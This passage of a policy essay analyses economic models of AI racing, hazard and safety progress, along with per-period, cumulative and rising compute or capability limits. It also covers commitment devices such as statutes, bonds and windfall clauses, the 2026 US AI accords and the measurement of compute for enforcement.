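Faster progress means less time at each risky level. Stopping forever at a level with any state hazard makes an eventual catastrophe certain. *Existential Risk and Growth* adds that richer societies will pay more for safety, so growth can also bring safer policies sooner. Its 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

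The result assumes that an acceleration speeds up everything that affects risk, including protective technologies. A limit on frontier AI slows one technology and can leave the others unaffected, so the result does not apply directly. If it did, a fixed cumulative limit would look bad, because it holds developers at a dangerous level indefinitely.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of this kind, in which the hazard is A(t) × (1 + t)^(−2). The second factor represents safety measures that improve with time regardless of A. If technology stays at its initial level of 1, the cumulative hazard is 1. If it grows with the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2. If it grows in proportion to 1 + t or faster, the cumulative hazard is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. So the effect of speed again depends on what else improves while developers wait.

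### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh combine state hazard, safety progress and competition in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, each of two firms chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and can pause and restart. A firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the leading firm's capability. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g < 1, whatever the firms do. It could represent alignment research (work on making AI pursue its developers' goals) or the readiness of institutions.

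Let D be the distance of the frontier above the threshold. If D is zero or less, there is no danger. If it is positive, a disaster can occur at a hazard rate that stays the same or rises with D. There is no step hazard, so pausing above the threshold doesn't end the danger until safety catches up. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A and a rival at B earns profits at the rate

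e^(αA − βB), with α > β > 0.

The firms discount future profits at a rate r, which must exceed α − β.

Two patterns of behaviour matter most. In the racing pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing pattern, firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold, then advance at speed g to stay exactly on it. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that is behind races to close the gap, while the leader usually waits for it, sometimes after one more short burst. But if the frontier is too far above the threshold, firms keep racing even in the pacing pattern, because they would lose too much by waiting.

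Which patterns can last depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual, possibly rising hazard. Fudenberg and Koh find two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and the firms cannot keep pacing together.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
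- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The cutoffs come from comparing danger with lost growth. If both firms slow from full speed to g, each loses (1 − g)α of profit growth from its own progress but avoids (1 − g)β of harm from its rival's. Both prefer this to racing if the hazard they avoid exceeds the difference, (1 − g)(α − β). If a firm slows down while its rival always races, the harm from the rival's progress does not fall, so the hazard must exceed (1 − g)α before even a brief slowdown is worthwhile.

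With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, r is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between the cutoffs, so both patterns are possible. From their formulas, pacing together from a tie on the threshold is worth 0.4 to each firm per unit of its starting profit, while racing is worth 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down until its rival catches up, and then races because the rival never stops racing, gets 0.340, slightly less than if it had raced from the start.

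In this example, an effective hazard of 0.3 is below the lower cutoff, so the firms race. If the actual hazard is a constant 0.3, they have a 26% chance of disaster within one unit of time and a 95% chance within ten. Firms can therefore fail to restrain themselves when the danger at any one moment looks modest, even if the risk over time is high. An outside limit would change their behaviour most in these cases.

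Faster safety progress, higher danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But when the hazard rises in proportion to D, racing can still be an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### How much danger competition can produce

So far the firms respond only to their current positions. Fudenberg and Koh also let them respond to the full history, which allows more elaborate agreements. At low hazards, every equilibrium from a tie on the threshold is still a permanent race if r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 5 when α = 2 and β = 1. This condition fails at r = 3 and a low hazard, so firms this patient might still find some way to restrain each other.

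They also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any date, which applies if the firms start level on the threshold, safety advances at more than half of full speed, and r exceeds α. Each firm can guarantee itself a minimum payoff because it can always race, or pause and leave its rival at the frontier, where the rival's own interest in avoiding disaster protects both. A path with too much danger would give a firm less than this minimum, so it cannot be an equilibrium. The bound rules out racing only where racing isn't already an equilibrium, so it offers little reassurance when the effective hazard is below the upper cutoff.

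The agreement that earns firms the most may be riskier than pacing. For some parameters in the middle region, both firms earn more by taking turns developing above the threshold than by staying at it. A regulator therefore cannot assume that an agreement between the firms will keep them at the threshold.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. In the last version of the model, a firm deploys each new capability after a fixed lag L, and only then does the capability become visible, earn profits and create danger. A firm that secretly develops at full speed can build up a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices. Pacing fails with any lag if the hazard is below the lower cutoff, and can survive with any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing can survive only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff. Racing is an equilibrium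 with every lag.

For a constant hazard and the values above, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a longest tolerable lag of 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could therefore help firms pace themselves by showing each firm what its rival has built before the rival deploys it.

### The safe path is a rising capability limit

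Fudenberg and Koh study whether firms can pace themselves without a government, but their model also shows what a regulator would want to impose. There is no danger as long as the frontier stays at or below the threshold. If the threshold starts at X₀, the safe rule is

frontier capability ≤ X₀ + gt.

This is a capability limit that rises with safety. A speed limit of g allows the same long-run pace but does not depend on where the frontier starts. In the table, safety advances by 0.4 units a year and firms can advance by at most 1 unit a year.

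| Rule | Frontier starts 2 units above the threshold | Frontier starts 2 units below |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit of 0.4 a year | Stays 2 units too high forever | Stays 2 units below forever |
| Permanent freeze at the starting capability | Safe after 5 years, but allows no progress after that | Safe, but allows no progress |
| Rising capability limit | A 5-year pause, then 0.4 a year | Full speed for 3.3 years, then 0.4 a year |

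The pause lasts 2/0.4 = 5 years, and the period at full speed lasts 2/(1 − 0.4) = 3.3 years. Suppose the yearly hazard is 0.1 for each unit above the threshold. If the frontier starts 2 units too high, the speed limit keeps the hazard at 0.2 a year, so the chance of disaster is 63% after five years and 86% after ten. Under the rising limit, the hazard falls steadily to zero during the pause, but the chance of disaster over those five years is still 39% because a system that is already too capable continues to exist.

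Firms are unlikely to choose so long a pause voluntarily. With the parameter values above and a constant hazard of 0.9, level firms will wait for safety to catch up only if that takes no more than about 0.12 units of time, and will otherwise race. They discount profits by about 31% over that time. These values illustrate the mechanism and don't describe real companies.

A cumulative compute limit that rises on a schedule can approximate the safe rule if it counts compute used before the limit took effect. The schedule would have to rise more slowly than safety does, to leave room for better algorithms. In this model, saving unused allowance does no harm below the threshold, so a developer that had fallen behind could use its savings to catch up. With step hazard, a sudden surge in compute use would be more dangerous.

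The larger difficulty is that regulators cannot observe the threshold. If the limit rises by 0.6 a year while safety advances by 0.4, a frontier that starts at the threshold will be 2 units above it after ten years. This uncertainty is one reason to consider an adaptive speed limit, which changes as regulators learn about the danger.

### Fixing the danger or fixing the delay

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves without anyone spending compute on it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan makes safety depend on research that uses compute, as in his racing model. The monthly hazard is

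[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where h is state hazard, k is step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves the hazard.

The main unknown is how much knowledge safety research produces. Gan estimates this from the AI Futures Project's earlier example, assuming that a 12-month pause caused the fall in risk from 75% to about 40%. By this estimate, a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

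A regulator might promise a ceiling on monthly hazard, or a deadline by which each level of capability must arrive. Rules that fix compute shares or the length of a pause also fix when each level arrives, because safety knowledge doesn't appear in the equation for capability. If safety research yields less than expected, the risk is higher than planned. Under a hazard ceiling, developers must slow down until they have enough safety knowledge to comply, so they take longer if the research falls short.

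The table shows this for two rules that each cause a year's delay at the fitted productivity. The first is Gan's industry-wide hazard ceiling of 0.0492 a month. The second sets minimum compute shares that leave 7.7% for capability research and 25% for safety. Risk changes are in percentage points, relative to the 75% risk at full speed.

| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Risk change under the ceiling | Delay under minimum shares | Risk change under minimum shares |
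|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 12 months | −10.5 | 12 months | −58.6 |
| Half | 25 months | +6.6 | 12 months | −34.7 |
| A quarter | 52 months | +20.1 | 12 months | −15.3 |

When research is weak, a ceiling can increase total risk because developers spend years just below it. Over the 30 months that the deadline allows, the ceiling alone guarantees only that the probability of catastrophe stays below 77%. A limit on cumulative hazard would control the total directly. For example, a limit of 0.105 would keep the probability of catastrophe at or below 10%.

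However, the increases in the table depend on Gan rescaling the danger so that full speed always carries a 75% risk. If he instead leaves the underlying danger unchanged and halves productivity, full speed carries a 93.5% risk and the ceiling lowers the risk to 88.1%.

If safety research achieves nothing, holding capability research to a constant share only adds exposure, and in Gan's scenario the minimum shares raise total risk by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and developers later pass through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit could vanish if step hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

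### Can a regulator promise both?

A rule can guarantee both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final system in Gan's scenario has a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling, so developers must halve it about 5.8 times. With all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, or 17.2 months in total. The 18-month climb and the permitted year of delay give developers 30 months, so no rule can guarantee both if productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the fitted value.

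This minimum ignores the compute needed for development, so Gan also looks for a policy that would work. In his learn-then-replay policy, developers put all their compute into safety research for a year and then follow the full-speed path a year late. By then, compute growth has cut the share they need for capability research to one eighth. If they put everything else into safety, they can keep both promises at a productivity of 0.69 or more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy works.

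This policy leaves a 2% probability of catastrophe at the fitted productivity and 8% at a productivity of 0.69, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. It amounts to a capability limit that stays flat for a year and then rises steeply. A constant limit on capability gains could not reproduce this pattern because it would spread the gains more evenly.

The policy works so well because Gan assumes that knowledge from early systems fully protects later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless over the climb and stronger systems triple the productivity of safety research, a 12-month pause cuts risk most when it starts in month nine, by 47.9 percentage points compared with 44.8 if it starts at once. But a later pause can come too late to keep the monthly hazard under the ceiling.

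The extra safety reduces the value customers receive. Under the version that leaves an 8% risk when productivity is low, they get no services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the fitted value, a version with a 7.5-month learning period also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1%. Better evidence about safety research would therefore let the regulator promise the same level of risk with a much smaller loss to customers.

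Lost services may not be the greatest harm from delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the interests of people alive today and compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Even when his models include safety progress, he finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. On that view, the limit that reduces danger most isn't necessarily the best one.

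### Nobody has measured the danger

The main objection to all these comparisons is that nobody has measured the hazard of frontier AI or how much safety research reduces it. Gan says this about safety research. He also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the probability that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, well below the 75% in his scenario. A lower probability leaves his productivity bounds unchanged only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

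Guesses about safety research differ even more. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that a year of alignment research might reduce existential risk from AI by about 1%. Gan's fitted rate of 8.3% a month would remove 64% of later hazard in a year. Here are the probabilities of catastrophe when the opening example uses each of these rates, reading the 1% as a proportional cut in the hazard of each step:

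| Yearly fall in hazard per unit | Race to 100 units, then stop | 20 units a year, stopping at 100 | 20 units a year forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% | 63% | 62% | Almost 100% |
| 22% | 59% | 43% | 55% |
| 64% | 46% | 18% | 18% |

If safety improves by 1% a year, the danger depends almost entirely on whether compute stops growing, and hardly at all on how fast it grows. Stopping at 100 units adds almost nothing if safety improves by 64% a year, but the speed of growth then matters a great deal. A regulator who doesn't know which rate is right has good reason to limit both speed and the total, since in this example the combination is never worse than either limit alone. The combination could be worse if reaching 100 units ended a large state hazard, because faster growth would then mean less time in danger.

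## Can governments and developers bind themselves to a limit?

These limits reduce danger only while people keep to them. A government may relax its limit later because an election, a slump or a foreign rival has changed what it wants. Developers that promise each other restraint may abandon the promise when one of them takes the lead. Economists call a rule time-consistent if its maker still wants to apply it when the time comes. The usual remedy for a promise that isn't time-consistent is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes backing out or makes it impossible.

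### When each limit starts to hurt

Without a limit, a hypothetical developer would use 20 units of compute a year. The table compares a per-period limit of 10 units with a fixed cumulative limit of 100.

| Compute the developer gives up | Each year, years 1–5 | Each year, years 6–10 | Total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-period limit of 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Fixed cumulative limit of 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |

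The developer gives up 100 units over ten years either way. Under the fixed limit, it gives up nothing for five years and then has to stop completely, while it still has its chips, staff and investors. It is therefore most tempted to break the rule when it reaches the limit. Governments have a similar problem, because the politicians who adopt a fixed limit can leave the unpopular part to their successors.

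A fixed limit is easier to sign but harder to keep because developers sacrifice nothing by complying for the first five years. Rivals therefore can't learn from that compliance who will stop when the limit binds in year six. Under the per-period limit, each developer sees every year whether the others accept a sacrifice, and can respond to a breach while most of the agreement remains.

However, a per-period limit gives lobbyists a chance every year to push for a higher allowance, and a government can raise it in steps too small to cause alarm. Raising the allowance by 10% a year would take it from 10 units to almost 24 by year ten. Breaking a fixed total, by contrast, is a single conspicuous event. A rising cumulative limit spreads the sacrifice over time much as a per-period limit does, and a developer that has saved some of its allowance has something to lose if the agreement collapses.

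The even spread in the table depends on unrestrained use staying at 20 units. If it grows, the developer gives up more every year under a constant allowance. Even a pause that both sides observe becomes more tempting to break, because computing capacity keeps growing in the meantime. In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan calculates that a follower would need 12 months to catch a halted leader at the start of a mutual pause, but only 5.74 months after both have complied for two years. The second figure rises only to 5.80 months if the full-speed climb takes 36 months instead of 18. A limit on compute use is therefore likely to become harder to keep unless something also limits hardware.

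### A cap that the regulator will still want later

A government would have less need to bind itself if it chose a rule that it would still want later. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for such a rule for cases where nobody yet knows whether a technology is good or bad.

In their model, a firm chooses a technology level l at each date. This level can represent how far the firm has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it, and the firm can raise it but never lower it. A higher l increases society's benefit in each period if the technology is good, and society's loss if it is bad. The firm's payoff is g(v), where v is society's payoff and g is an increasing, convex function with g(0) = 0. Convexity makes the firm more willing to gamble than society is, either because the firm captures an outsized share of large gains or because it bears too little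 of the losses.

People learn about the technology in two ways:

- In learning by doing, a higher level produces new information. The danger is that the firm may scale up something harmful that it cannot undo.
- In learning by waiting, information arrives with time while the level stays the same. Waiting delays the benefits if the technology turns out to be good.

The model allows for facts that depend on both scale and time, such as a side effect that appears only at a large scale and only after several years. The firm always knows at least as much as the regulator.

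The regulator may use taxes, payments or bans, and may base them on the whole path the firm has taken. But it doesn't know what the firm will learn privately or how keen the firm is to gamble. It therefore judges each rule by its worst case. It picks the rule that maximises

the minimum, over everything the firm might learn and want, of E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ Vₜ],

where Vₜ is society's expected payoff at date t, given the level the firm chooses under the rule, and β is a discount factor.

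Under the rule in Koh and Sanguanmoo's Theorem 1, the regulator works out which path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. It then caps the firm at that path's level at each date. The cap is adaptive because the regulator's preferred path depends on what it learns along the way.

The proof has two halves. One possibility is that the firm knows exactly what the regulator knows. No rule can then do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that plan. The harder half shows that the cap does guarantee this much. A firm under the cap either follows the regulator's plan or stays below it. If it stays below, it must prefer to hold back given what it knows, and since it is keener to gamble than society, society must gain from its restraint too. The proof makes this exact by showing that

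society's gain from restraint ≥ the firm's gain from restraint / g′(0),

where g′(0) is the slope of g just above zero.

A small example with invented numbers and no discounting illustrates the rule. A technology can be off or at full scale for two years. There is a 60% chance that it is good, in which case society gains 1 a year at full scale. Otherwise, society loses 1 a year at full scale. The firm gains as much as society if the technology is good but bears only half the loss if it is bad. After one year, everyone learns whether it is good or bad.

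| Choice | Value to society | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full scale at once | 2 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.4 | 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 0.8 |
| Wait a year, then scale up only if good | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Society prefers to wait, but the firm prefers to start immediately, so the optimal cap is zero in year one. In year two, the cap allows full scale after good news and stays at zero after bad news.

### Why the plain cap is time-consistent

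The same example shows how a regulator can stop supporting its own limit. If the regulator announces a permanent ban and the news is good, keeping the ban in year two makes society worse off by 1. The regulator would then want to lift the ban, and a firm that foresees this will not believe the announcement. A fixed cumulative limit has the same weakness whenever evidence might later show that more development is safe.

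Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, after every possible history, including those the rule should have prevented, no replacement would do at least as well in every case the regulator considers possible and better in some. A rule can fail this test for three reasons. First, a firm that knows the regulator cannot commit may speed up or hold back just to influence future rules. Second, the regulator may learn that a case it had guarded against is impossible, so a rule designed for that case no longer makes sense. Third, the regulator may lose its reason to follow the plan once the technology has advanced.

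Theorem 2 states that, for technologies with a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only time-consistent rule that achieves the best worst case over both learning and preferences. Any other rule that achieves this worst case must set the same cap and let the firm go up to it without a net penalty, so it can differ only in the payments below the cap. If those payments reward the firm for going further, the regulator will later want to flatten them so that a firm with bad news stops sooner, which means the rule is not time-consistent.

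Koh and Sanguanmoo call their rule a speed limit, but formally it caps the level l at each date. If the cap is 10, 20 and 30 in successive years and a firm stays at 10 through year two, it may jump to 30 in year three. A per-period limit of 10 would hold it to 20. The rule is a rising cumulative limit with an adjustable schedule if l is a developer's running total of compute, and a rising capability limit if l is capability. A strict per-period limit doesn't generally meet the theorem's conditions, because a firm that has held back cannot catch up to the cap. A fixed cumulative limit is the special case where the cap never changes, and it is optimal only if the regulator would never want to change it.

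Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider safety work that can turn a bad technology into a good one over time, perhaps more slowly at higher levels. Waiting then improves protection as well as providing information, and both theorems still hold if the plan is suitably modified.

### What the theorems leave out

The model has only one firm, so it leaves out competition, its most important omission for AI. A developer that privately learns bad news might still push up to the cap because it expects its rival to do so. If it always went to the cap, society would still get the value of the regulator's plan but would lose the benefit of the developer's private caution. More complicated responses to rivals could do worse, and the theorems don't cover them. Competition between countries also changes the regulator's plan. A government may want a cap of 20 while its rival is at 20 and a cap of 40 once the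 rival reaches 40, so even a time-consistent rule may give other countries little assurance.

The model also assumes that the regulator can see the level, can impose unlimited penalties for any excess, and has the same goals at every date. The theorems explain why a well-meaning regulator would keep an adaptive cap as evidence arrives, but not why a new government with other priorities would. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. They also think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, so they don't claim that a cap should already bind.

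A government may also promise something it can't deliver. If safety research makes less progress than expected, the regulator in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* may have to break either its ceiling on danger or its limit on delay. A compute allowance is easier to keep in this respect because the regulator controls it directly, but the remaining danger is then uncertain.

Governments can change course quickly, as the United States recently has on AI. President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, on safe and trustworthy AI, in October 2023. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to NDTV's *Trump Signs Order Giving Government Access To AI Models Before Release*. In June 2026, worried about Anthropic's Mythos model, Trump signed a new order under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Senator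 Mark Warner complained, in remarks carried by Newsday, that the administration had to redo "something it hastily dismantled in its first year".

Governments can also act forcefully without a settled rule. Fortune (2026) reported that in June the US government effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then let them return after the company strengthened security. The government's framework for reviewing new models is both voluntary and secret. A developer that slows down can hardly be confident that its rivals face the same rule if nobody outside the process can read it.

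### What developers' promises have been worth

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* records a 2023 promise by seven companies to test their systems internally and externally before release. Anthropic went further and pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That pledge worked like a capability limit, since it would have restricted the company little until its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 because of competition. According to Semafor, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A promise with that condition is easier to believe because Anthropic gives up less by keeping it, but it also restrains the company much less because leads at the frontier are short.

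In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the industry must improve frontier capabilities more slowly. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that at most laboratories an outsider can ask questions, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Evaluators could make a later limit more credible by confirming who complies, but their access doesn't oblige a company to slow down.

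The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed later that month, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to have internal safety controls, an internal team to check that the controls work, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee the results. The text allows that governments may one day make these steps law, but Gan observes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that even then every developer could choose its own speed. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

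On 3 December 2026, officials and the companies agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim to" have the board committee review compliance by 31 January as well. The dates make a broken promise easier to notice, but none of the milestones concerns compute, capability or speed, and the Accord sets no penalties.

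Gan argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold either. The table gives a rough estimate, based on his equations, of how much a developer would gain by breaking one. Three developers promise to limit capability research to the same share of their compute. One then secretly chooses roughly the share that benefits it most, while the other two keep the pledge throughout.

| | Strict pledge: 0.06% of compute | Looser pledge: 10% of compute |
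|---|---|---|
| Share the cheat chooses | 5% | 35% |
| When the cheat reaches F = 1 | Month 33 instead of 69 | Month 20 instead of 28 |
| Its chance of the prize (one third if it complies) | 88% | 48% |
| Probability of catastrophe | 19% instead of 6% | 59% instead of 52% |
| Gain in the cheat's expected payoff | About 70% | About 5% |

The figures for cheating follow from the formulas and the risks under compliance that Gan published. They illustrate how much the temptation to cheat depends on the strictness of the pledge. A pledge that removes most of the danger also offers the largest gain to whoever breaks it. The gains would be smaller if rivals noticed early and sped up too, which is why detection lags and trust mattered so much in the earlier models.

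### Making a broken promise expensive

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some versions of their racing model. The right device depends on who is making the promise and when the limit starts to bind.

A statute binds a government more tightly than an executive order, because a later government needs a vote in the legislature to repeal it. Legislators can easily write a fixed total or a rising schedule into law, but an adaptive cap is harder because someone must be able to change it. The law could let a regulator tighten the cap at once but require public evidence and a waiting period before loosening it. This would protect against lobbying, though it would also delay loosening the cap after good news. Repeal or lax enforcement can still defeat a statute, and Congress can also override state laws. Crowell & Moring's *White House National AI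 Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws* (2026) describes how the administration asked Congress in March to override state AI laws that the administration considers cumbersome.

A licence could make a developer's right to sell AI services, or to rent large numbers of chips, conditional on compliance. This suits a per-period limit well, because the government can check compliance at each renewal and the developer always has next year's business to lose. Under a fixed cumulative limit, licensing works better if inference doesn't count towards the limit, because a developer that has used up its research budget can still earn money from customers and will want to keep its licence. If inference does count, a developer that has reached the limit has no compute left to serve customers, so losing the licence is a small threat. The government may also not dare to withdraw a licence. Rosenbacke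 and colleagues note that governments regulate companies they also depend on for their own operations. A smaller penalty, such as a cut in next year's allowance, may be more believable.

Developers could also deposit money that they forfeit if they exceed the limit. To deter cheating, the expected loss has to be larger than the gain. Under the strict pledge in the table, the bond would have to equal about 70% of a compliant developer's expected earnings if detection were certain, and about 140% if the authority caught only half of all cheats. For the looser pledge, the figures would be about 5% and 10%, respectively. Bonds therefore seem better suited to moderate per-period limits, where the authority can also return part of the money after each year of compliance. For a fixed limit, the authority would have to hold the full amount until the limit binds. A developer that expects to dominate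 the world economy may still be willing to forfeit any bond.

Economists call a pledge that takes effect only if every competitor signs an assurance contract. It removes the fear of being the only one to slow down. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that signing is then rational for a firm if it would be better off with everyone signing than with nobody signing. The idea works with any limit. But one holdout can block the agreement, so the contract might instead require only signatories that together control, say, 90% of frontier compute. The contract also doesn't stop a firm from breaking its pledge later. A clause that frees everyone if one member cheats would punish the cheater, but under a fixed or rising cumulative limit it could also release a surge of saved compute.

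An independent body could hold the developers' allowances and release them on fixed dates, while cloud companies refuse to run large workloads for any developer without an allowance. This suits a rising cumulative limit best, because the body always has future allowances to withhold and can confiscate the unused balance of a developer that cheats. Under a fixed limit, a developer could ask for its entire allowance at the start, leaving the body with nothing to withhold. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a related contract that would give an outsider the authority to stop a developer, and they want that authority tested under independent observation. Such arrangements fail if developers own chips that run without anyone's permission, or if a government pressures the independent body to release allowances early.

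### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause, an idea that O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, reduces the temptation itself. Firms promise in advance to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI to good causes. Bova and colleagues add this promise to a racing model in which more safety slows a firm down. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability over the next firm and let e, between 0 and 1, measure how bad it is for a firm to lose to a rival. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner chooses safety

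s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1,

and s is also the probability of avoiding disaster. If the winner donates a fraction τ of the prize, e falls to

e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd),

where d measures how little firms value the donations. It is 0 if they value a donation as much as winning themselves, and 1 if they consider it as bad as a disaster.

With Δ = 0.2 and e = 0.8, for example, safety is 0.25 without a clause, so the chance of disaster is 75%. If firms pledge half of the prize and d is 0.2, safety rises to 0.45 and the chance of disaster falls to 55%. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.41, and the loser's from 0.05 to about 0.23. The winner gains despite giving away half the prize because disaster is less likely. A pledge of 79% would remove the risk of disaster in this example.

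Bova and colleagues find that firms have most to gain from a clause when the race is most dangerous, and that firms rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The researchers worry more that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. The clause also does little about goals other than money, such as military power.

Profit-sharing can support a limit, though it doesn't itself restrict compute. It works best with a fixed cumulative limit or a capability limit, because it reduces the reward for exceeding the limit when the temptation to do so is greatest. It has less effect on yearly competition for customers, unless the profit-sharing clause also covers ordinary profits.

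### When rivals are not allowed to agree

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or output. An agreement to limit compute could come close to this if it restricts the compute that serves customers, because scarcer services would tend to cost more. A limit on capability research alone is easier to defend. Gan notes that such a limit moves compute from research to customers at any given level of capability, though customers also wait longer for better models. He doesn't conclude that customers would be better off overall, because his model has no prices or demand.

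US guidance leaves some room for cooperation by applying the "rule of reason" to qualifying research joint ventures and standards development. This test weighs an agreement's benefits against its harms instead of treating it as automatically illegal. The Accord already raises the issue because its signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards, though these concern safety controls rather than speed.

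Officials may hesitate to bring antitrust cases against AI companies. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic adviser, advises competition authorities to be wary of intervening in AI. But he also calls it "a blessing" that laboratories overtake each other every week, and a pact on speed would aim to slow that competition. His advice also doesn't bind courts, foreign authorities or the next administration.

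The legal risk is greatest for pledges that depend on every rival signing, because these are explicit agreements between competitors. A court may refuse to enforce one that breaks competition law. A government can avoid much of this risk by imposing the limit itself, because companies that each obey a law have not agreed with each other to slow down. A bloc of governments could do the same by treaty, with each applying the limit under its own law.

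### Contracts that bind developers to speed

Most of the strong commitments developers have already made push them towards more compute. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these agreements run for years, and the company is also preparing to sell shares to the public. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that investors will not let the companies slow down.

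That conclusion may be too strong, because the effect depends on what a limit covers. If a company must pay for chips even if it doesn't use them, a cap on all its compute leaves it paying for idle hardware, but a cap on research compute alone lets it use the same chips to serve customers, provided there is enough demand. Its spending on chips would then support more services instead of faster development.

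The two limits also cause losses at different times. If the developer in the opening example has contracted for 20 units a year for ten years, either limit leaves it with 100 units it cannot use. The per-period limit causes a loss in year one, before the developer can renegotiate. The fixed limit gives it five years to find another buyer for the chips, unless it races and uses up its allowance much sooner. A regulator could reduce the conflict between limits and contracts by announcing a limit well in advance and requiring new contracts to let developers cut their orders if the limit takes effect. Suppliers would charge for that right, so developers have little reason to buy it before they expect a limit.

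## How could each limit be measured and enforced?

Every penalty discussed so far, such as a forfeited bond or a lost licence, requires someone to show that a developer broke the limit. How hard that is depends on what the limit counts.

### What an inspector needs to know

To enforce a per-period limit, inspectors need to know how much compute a developer is using now, regardless of what it did in earlier years. They can calculate this with the hardware formula from the first section, by counting chips and using power readings to estimate roughly how hard the chips are working.

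If the limit covers only research, inspectors must also distinguish research from serving customers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that measurements such as power draw may reveal whether chips are developing AI or running it. Scher and colleagues explain that the MIRI draft treaty would also let inspectors slow the connections between chips to make permitted inference easier to distinguish from banned training.

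This separation gets harder as training itself involves more inference. Erben and colleagues give the early example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing a move took about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP, while learning from it took about 10¹¹. More than 99% of the compute went into playing, so an inspector who saw only the type of computation might have mistaken the training for ordinary use. A developer could run research and customer services on separate chips, though this may slow some of its work. A limit on all compute avoids the problem but also restricts services to customers.

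A cumulative limit needs the same readings for every year without a gap. If it counts compute from before the rule, it also needs a starting balance, which is hard to establish because nobody was inspecting at the time. One way to check a developer's claims about an old model is to estimate the training compute from the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) in the training text, two to process the token and four to learn from it. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this formula gives 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than a more detailed calculation.

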